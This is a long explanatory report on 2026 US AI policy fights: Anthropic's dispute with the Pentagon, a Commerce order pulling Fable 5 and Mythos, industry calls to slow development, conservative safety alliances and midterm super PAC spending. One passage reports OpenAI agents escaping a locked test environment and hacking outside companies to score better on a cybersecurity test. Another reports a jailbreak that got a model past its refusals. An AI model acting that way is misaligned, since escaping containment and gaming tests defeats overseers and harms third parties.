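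As of late November, the label under the wider law was in force and Lin's ruling still blocked the government-wide ban. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

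### Who supported Anthropic

Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former military leaders, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. In Lin's court, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse".

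Business groups worried about their own contracts, and TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had fought Anthropic over SB 53, now supported it. After the September ruling, CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court had turned a law against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive purchasing tool. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials urged the full court to reconsider, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

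Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan, joined a brief with IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation three days after Anthropic sued. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

Most of the main safety groups are missing from that list, including FLI, MIRI, ControlAI, ARI, Encode and the Center for AI Safety. They may have objected elsewhere, and procurement law is not their speciality. They also had a reason to avoid publicly supporting Anthropic, because critics had spent the previous autumn accusing them of working for it. Still, FLI has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, so its absence is a little surprising.

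### The order of June 12

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model in its powerful Mythos class available to the general public. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not to permanent residents.

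Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it turned off both models for everyone. Axios reported that the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that reportedly got Fable 5 to help with security work it had initially refused. *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* (Duque, 2026) describes the competing accounts. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had reported the problem, and that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that people could find without it.

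News reports said the tip came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so he is unlikely to have invented a problem to hurt the company, but he could have been wrong about how serious it was. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, argued that the researchers had gotten the kind of help that people defending computer systems need every day. More than 100 experts said in a joint letter that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

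Semafor reported another possible reason for the order, a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This would explain the order's nationality rule better than the jailbreak does, since such a rule makes some sense against foreign spies but does nothing to stop an American criminal from misusing Fable 5. But Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the order.

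### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

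Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several problems with applying this to a chatbot:

- The law requires a "release" of technology. A user who types a question gets an answer, but never sees the model's code or its weights.
- The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.
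- The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, yet it covered foreigners from everywhere. It did not explain what military use the models would serve.
- The rules exempt some software that is already widely available, and Fable 5 may have qualified.

The department's best reply would be that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic had complained Chinese companies do. But an expert can similarly, with much work, convert finished software back into something like its source code, and the rules on exports to foreigners inside the United States still exclude finished software.

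Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology, for instance if it explained how to make a restricted item. This theory is more plausible, but Commerce had restricted the models as a whole and had not identified any dangerous answers.

A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23. On July 1, 19 days after the letter, Anthropic regained permission to offer both models, which made the legal question much less urgent.

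### Advocates and a power without rules

Rozenshtein argued in a Lawfare article, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the United States now had a "kill switch" for frontier AI but no standard for using it. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should have such a power, with protections against arbitrary use, but those protections were not in place when the government issued the order.

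Safety advocates such as ControlAI and FLI, which had wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models, were in a similar position. The June order showed that the government could withdraw a frontier model within hours. That ability is valuable to someone who thinks a future model might cause a catastrophe, because officials might not have weeks for hearings once millions of people were using it.

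An emergency could justify the order's speed, but the government never published its evidence or the test that Fable 5 had failed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the order prevented any harm, which makes it hard for advocates to cite it as a success. The order may also have discouraged other developers from warning officials about their own models, since Anthropic had warned about the Mythos class more loudly than anyone.

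### Retaliation or a real security concern

The evidence that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic is strong, though retaliation does not explain everything the Pentagon did. Any military would want to avoid a supplier that might refuse a mission, and ending the contract would have been an ordinary response. Hegseth went much further and tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Michael's own memo listed hostility in the press among the reasons.

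The government also did not behave as if it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos. The D.C. Circuit may be right that the refusal led to the government's actions, but the refusal does not explain why the punishment extended so far beyond the contract.

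The argument that the government was retaliating against Anthropic is weaker for the June order. Mythos-class models really were good at hacking, and two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not their only target. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but if Sacks's account is accurate, it had already turned down a request.

Bad relations probably still made the government's response harsher. Ball wondered whether the White House was using the law as a weapon against Anthropic. Axios reported a complaint that the company had not done "a great job" of speaking to the administration and appreciating their ideological differences. A purely technical decision about a dangerous model would not normally take that into account.

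### What Anthropic's conciliatory approach achieved

In October 2025 Amodei cited Anthropic's Pentagon agreement as evidence that the company and the administration wanted the same things. Five months later the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. Emphasizing shared goals did not protect the company once the two sides disagreed about something the Pentagon considered essential.

Anthropic kept its conciliatory tone while it sued, but this did not get the label removed. Amodei apologised for a leaked memo in which he had called OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "safety theater". In a later Anthropic statement, he also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition and stressed how much the company had in common with the department.

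Accommodation may have helped Anthropic keep talking with other officials. Amodei held what the company called productive talks with senior White House officials in April, and in June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a key figure in negotiations over the export order, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). But officials also had a reason to keep talking because they wanted to use Mythos to protect the government's computer systems, and most nonprofits that try accommodation have nothing comparable to offer.

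## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

In the second half of 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, employees and chief executives of the leading AI companies began saying publicly that AI development might have to slow down. They wanted the government's help. The administration answered that they were free to slow down on their own. Critics again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, with better arguments than before.

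### From the July letter to the November plan

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

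A week later, on July 28, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that the resulting systems could improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They said competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but did not yet ask for a slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic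 endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He said the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. His complaint was mainly about the companies, but his post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it probably put pressure on politicians too. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026).

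Four days after Coxon's post, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps, each of which needed something different from governments:

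- Frontier companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would be "legally challenging", so he asked for government support.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they complied.

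Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed within hours, Trent reports.

On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation. Congress would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

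Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

### The administration's answers

The Washington Post reported that Trump rejected the September calls, citing competition from China (cited in Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said on television that companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. He also opposed a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed.

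David Sacks, the former AI czar, gave the fullest answer. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also questioned METR's independence.

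Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and it spares officials from having to predict which models are dangerous. But a company pays only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for the worst harms that advocates fear. Amodei replied in November that AI needs regulation as well as liability, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. That answered Sacks's objection about overriding product liability, but not his objection to government approval.

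On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

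Amodei was more positive. He wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is probably the closest the government came to the international effort the July signatories wanted, though it is only for sharing information and cannot slow AI development.

The November plan did no better in Washington. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called it "regulatory capture", and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

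### Two labs that agree to wait

Suppose two labs, A and B, each plan to launch a new model in March, but both would like three more months to test it. A could legally wait alone, but B would still launch in March and take some of A's customers. A's delay would achieve very little, because B's model would be no safer. B's managers have the same worry about A, so both labs launch in March even though both would have preferred June.

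US antitrust law may stop the two labs from solving this by agreeing on June. It restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they sell, and this one would deny customers three months of better models and perhaps lower prices. Good intentions may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

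Congress could solve this by exempting such agreements, and Saunders writes that it already has a bill that would do what the companies want. It could also legally require both labs to wait, so they would not need an agreement. Amodei's September essay relied partly on agreements between companies, while his November plan relied mostly on legal duties. Sacks opposed both an exemption and an approval system, and instead offered the first case, in which A waits alone. A fixed waiting period is not quite an approval system, because no official has to say yes, but the power to block risky training comes close to one.

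The proposed exemption had critics on the left as well. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse" and offered their own way to structure safety talks. The companies can do a good deal without an exemption, since sharing test methods or warning each other about incidents carries much less legal risk than agreeing on launch dates. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed the July letter that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. An exemption would also be hard to police, since executives who may lawfully discuss release dates could easily end up discussing prices too.

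### Why the capture charge was stronger

In 2025 Sacks claimed that Anthropic spread fear as a strategy, but he could not show this, and the main law Anthropic supported cost start-ups nothing directly. In September 2026 the political communication scholar Dave Karpf made a better case because it did not depend on Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company.

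Anthropic's position had changed a lot in a year. It now led the market, and a slowdown tends to protect the leader. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. It wanted the government to require its competitors to adopt the testing and auditing it already had in place. By November 30 the shares were trading, and Parekh reports that they rose about 8% that morning on news of the plan. One morning's price is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have expected the plan to hurt the company.

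The proposed rules were also more intrusive than the publishing and reporting duties in California's SB 53. In August, people had argued over an "AI DMV", named after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. The phrase was probably a criticism of the mandatory, aviation-style testing that Amodei had called for in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Few companies train frontier models, so a long queue seems unlikely, though any long wait would favour the companies with enough money to wait.

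In October, Sacks wrote that an "Anthropic-written" bill was circulating in Congress and would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

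That threshold is a tenth of California's. If a training run at California's threshold costs tens of millions of dollars, one at 10^25 costs less than $10 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price keeps falling. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would solve this problem. Without one, the bill would be much stronger evidence of regulatory capture than anything Sacks cited in 2025.

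Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argued that an evaluator who does similar work alongside the staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that if evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people invested in Anthropic. Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thought a closer comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

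Conservatives were asking similar questions. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) wondered who stood to benefit most from his rules.

### What the plan would cost Anthropic

Karpf's argument about evaluators is persuasive against a voluntary scheme, in which Anthropic could send them away, but weaker against a law. Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators in the September essay. Congress could have a public agency choose and pay them, which would deal with most of Karpf's objections. The evaluators would then have the same access to Anthropic as to OpenAI, and officials could block an Anthropic training run as easily as anyone else's. Because of the export order in June, Anthropic had more experience than its competitors of the government stopping a model.

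Amodei's position on state laws also counts against the accusation. In 2025 he wanted a federal standard that could later replace them. In a November 2026 passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That would deny Anthropic the uniform federal rules that, as Yandle noted, national companies often like.

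The support of Altman, Musk and Hassabis makes it less likely that the September plan was a trick to beat OpenAI or Google, because competitors seldom welcome a rule designed to hurt them. But it isn't evidence against the suspicion that established companies were closing the market to newcomers, which is what Sacks meant by a cartel.

Trent treated Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay as parts of one long marketing campaign. That is hard to believe of Coxon, who left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. But his sacrifice is weak evidence about the company's motives. Anthropic's own sacrifices have been modest so far. Six weeks is a real delay in a fast market, but a leading company can withstand it.

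The charge of regulatory capture was reasonable in 2026, though it had not been a year earlier, but it depends on provisions that Congress could change. It would be much weaker against a law with a high threshold and evaluators whom the companies do not pay.

### Stop, or help the most responsible company lead

People who think the danger is severe already disagreed about whether to press developers to stop or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. The November essay also sharpened that disagreement.

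Amodei defends the second view and has an obvious interest in it. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This works best for the leading company, but he concedes that leading also accelerates the whole field. Hubinger's choice fits the same view. He said he shared much of Coxon's fear, but he was working on alignment inside Anthropic at the time.

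Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland argues, American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

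The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is blunter. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he had written. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

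Mowshowitz is closer to Lifland and Häggström than to Amodei. He supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so spreading them does not justify speeding up the race.

Much of this depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. Häggström assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days in total. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is roughly the lower end of what Amodei wants and far less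 than Lifland wants. Even that estimate assumes the companies would make little progress with their older models during the waits.

For now the two sides could support some of the same legislation, since Lifland calls the November plan "a step in the right direction". They would disagree about whether to help Anthropic stay ahead while Congress considers the legislation.

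## Conservative allies and the 2026 elections

By the time Trump turned down the AI companies' calls for a slowdown in September 2026, some safety advocates had spent months pressing him from outside by helping to organise his own supporters against the AI industry. Donors who wanted regulation were also putting tens of millions of dollars into the November midterm elections. Trump's supporters asked him for compulsory testing of AI models but got a voluntary version. All the candidates whom the industry's critics attacked lost in November, though probably for reasons that had little to do with AI safety.

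### How Humans First began

Joe Allen, who covered technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, thought conservatives would turn against the AI industry if somebody explained it to them. In 2025 he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, and by his account they began discussing a new group that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in California, and the centre gave it a start-up loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

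Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing, and it held at least nine town halls that month, Spitfire News reports. In April it relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", chaired by Amy Kremer, who had led the right wing. Allen left the group, having wanted a movement for people of any party or none.

Kremer organised some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and later founded several groups that supported Trump. She helped obtain the permit for the Washington rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another former Tea Party organiser, had recommended her to the centre's staff. Officials can't dismiss Kremer as a Democratic front as easily as they could a San Francisco nonprofit.

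### The letter of May 18

In mid-May Humans First sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatories, and Axios revealed it on May 18. Bannon and around three dozen church leaders signed, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The letter called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. It compared them to nuclear materials and aircraft, and warned that they could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. Steinhauser and FLI's Jason Van Beek also signed, as The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* notes, so the safety groups' involvement was public.

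This request went further than most safety groups' requests a year earlier. Requiring government approval before release amounts to licensing, and only ControlAI had asked for licences in the March 2025 filings. Axios reported that even the officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval.

Kremer claimed the order Trump signed in June as a win, even though it was voluntary, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. That claim is generous, because the White House was considering oversight before the letter arrived and the order got weaker afterwards. The letter may have made it harder for Trump to drop the subject altogether, but Sacks's reported objections seem to have had more influence than its 60 signatures.

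### FLI's meeting in New Orleans

FLI had tried a broader alliance. In January 2026 it invited about 90 political, religious and labour leaders to a New Orleans hotel without telling them who else was coming, according to a Verge article excerpted in Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). FLI published the resulting declaration on March 4. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists endorsers who rarely agree, including Bannon, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

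Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles in five groups. The seven in the first group contain most of what FLI had wanted from the Action Plan. They would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. They would also require off-switches and forbid systems that can copy themselves or improve themselves without human direction. The other 26 are mostly about monopolies, jobs, family life, children, privacy and liability. The one headed "Pre-Deployment Safety Testing" is about chatbots that might make users suicidal or worsen their mental illness, an important problem but not the one FLI was founded to solve.

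The signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, so Bannon's signature does not commit him to supporting a ban on superintelligence. FLI also reported that 83% of Americans agreed that "humanity must remain in control of AI", but few people would disagree with that. The declaration is better evidence that politicians in either party can criticise AI companies without breaking with their own party.

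### Whether the movement was manufactured

Critics on the right called Humans First "astroturf", meaning that a hidden backer funded and directed what looked like a spontaneous campaign. Jordan Schachtel made the fullest case in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He argued that effective altruists knew conservatives distrusted them and needed a vehicle "that didn't look like it came from them". He wrote that the group's website did not name the people who had incorporated it and that its early Instagram posts showed mostly staff from allied organisations. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien added that Humans First organised its protests through Action Network, a platform for progressive causes. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September the administration was attacking effective altruism directly for promoting AI "doom".

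The record supports much of what Schachtel wrote about the founders and the money. The Center for AI Safety's staff created Humans First, and a loan from the centre paid the group's early bills. Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz funds, had given the centre more than $10.5 million by early 2024. In the summer of 2026, Kremer told Transformer, whose main funder is also Open Philanthropy, that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan. She would not say how large it was, and the group did not answer a question about its other funders.

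Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had given the centre nothing for several years, and that the group had already separated from the centre when she joined. The first claim may be literally true, but the centre that made the loan had received millions from his foundation. The claim about the separation is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account, in which the centre's staff were looking for someone to lead the conservative half when Steinhauser suggested Kremer.

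She has a better answer on whether the opinions are real. Schachtel accepts that Bannon and Beck probably came to distrust AI on their own, but complains that the organisers "harvested" those views. Finding people who already agree with you and giving them something to sign is ordinary politics. Schachtel is not neutral either. He advises Innovation Council Action, whose directors include executives at David Sacks's venture capital firm, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026).

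Transformer's reporter also went to a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, that Humans First co-hosted in July. More than 30 people stood in wildfire smoke and heavy rain to oppose a data centre. The protesters, who included Democrats and Republicans, were plainly angry, but those the reporter spoke to seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name.

The charge is mostly right about the organisation but largely wrong about the people it organises. Humans First could have avoided some of the trouble by disclosing the loan on its first day. Advocates weaken their demands for transparency from AI companies when a group they created won't name its funders.

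### What the allies wanted

Few of these allies share the advocates' main fear. Allen told Transformer he was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin. He objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can help people surpass human limits, because he thinks it puts human invention above God's creation. Kremer says stories of chatbots manipulating children led her to get involved. Many religious conservatives regard AI as a "false god", according to Fortune (2026), and others fear for their jobs.

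These differences did not weaken the May letter, which was entirely about frontier models. They mattered more in Humans First's next campaign, which opposed data centres. The group held a national day of protest in July and planned a bus tour for September. The protesters complained largely about water, energy and noise. Stopping one data centre in New Jersey does very little to address the fear that a model will deceive its developers, because the company can build in another state and nobody has tested the model. Some advocates would welcome any limit on computing power, but scattered local bans are a poor way to impose one.

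Allies with different aims may also accept different compromises, as Marsha Blackburn briefly did over state AI laws in 2025. The White House's March 2026 proposal offered safety advocates very little, but a parent who joined the movement because of chatbots might reasonably have accepted it for its child protections.

The advocates still gained a good deal from the alliance. Conservative populists did much to defeat the moratorium in the Senate in July 2025, and an FLI poll in May 2026 found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, Fortune reports. A Republican White House has more reason to listen to Kremer than to Hendrycks. The alliance seems to work best when the advocates help write a specific request, as in May, and worst when the movement chooses its own targets.

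### The super PACs

The second way advocates pressed the administration was by trying to change who sat in Congress. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The AI industry's main super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of its largest donors, but he withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

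Public First, the main safety network, has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Such a gift can still help campaigns, because covering a nonprofit's other work can free other donors' money for elections. Dario Amodei personally gave the network another $1 million. Like Brockman, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the elections.

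Two newer committees specialise in attacks and belong to the group that Gage calls AI populists, who care mostly about who controls the technology. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", and its sister group warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

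| Network | Who is behind it | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million from each investor and from the couple) | Lost its three most competitive races; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th District |
| Public First | Anthropic, through the nonprofit; Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
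| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees; unions of teachers and professors | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | All six targets lost |

By Gage's count, safety and populist committees had spent $44.4 million by November 6, and industry-aligned committees $27.9 million. The industry's opponents thus outspent it by more than half, although the industry had been expected to have far more money. Other counts differ somewhat. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that puts the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million.

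### New York's 12th District

Nearly a third of the money went to one Democratic House primary, held in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

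Bores came second after the industry spent $8 million to defeat him. Leading the Future could claim that it had punished him for writing a law it disliked and warned other legislators. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, Hashim and Irwin report.

Public First can't take much comfort from this, since it spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and lost. It is also unclear from the result how the spending affected the race. Bores might have lost by more without the help, or the attacks might have made him better known. Both men supported AI regulation, so voters who cared about it probably chose between them on other grounds.

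The industry became more cautious afterwards. By late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to Sledge. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Eleven targets, eleven defeats

Leading the Future's largest general election effort was in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

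The populists had the most striking record, as all ten people they targeted lost. The total is 11 if Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, is counted twice because he was on both committees' lists. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats.

If each of those nine had a 90% chance of losing before anybody ran an advertisement about AI, all nine would lose about 39% of the time even if the advertisements had no effect. If each had only an even chance, a clean sweep would be impressive, because it would happen about once in 500 elections. Nobody knows the true odds, but a vulnerable Republican was probably much more likely to lose than to win in such a good year for Democrats. A national swing also tends to defeat many candidates together, which makes a sweep even more likely.

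The committees also chose which races to enter. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group targeted candidates in competitive districts. Tomorrow Together announced its $4 million campaign only three weeks before the election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) shows how much the choice of races can affect a record. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The industry also spent $64 million trying to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate. Husted lost anyway, so it is doubtful that a share of Tomorrow Together's $4 million caused his defeat.

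Florida's 25th District is a rough test of whether party or AI mattered more, because the usual sides were reversed. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. Across Public First's races, too, the candidates' party predicted the results much better than the group's support did. The best evidence that AI mattered more is the defeat of Jimmy Gomez of California, the only Democrat the populists targeted. A swing towards Democrats can't easily explain his defeat, but he may have lost for local reasons.

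### What voters were angry about

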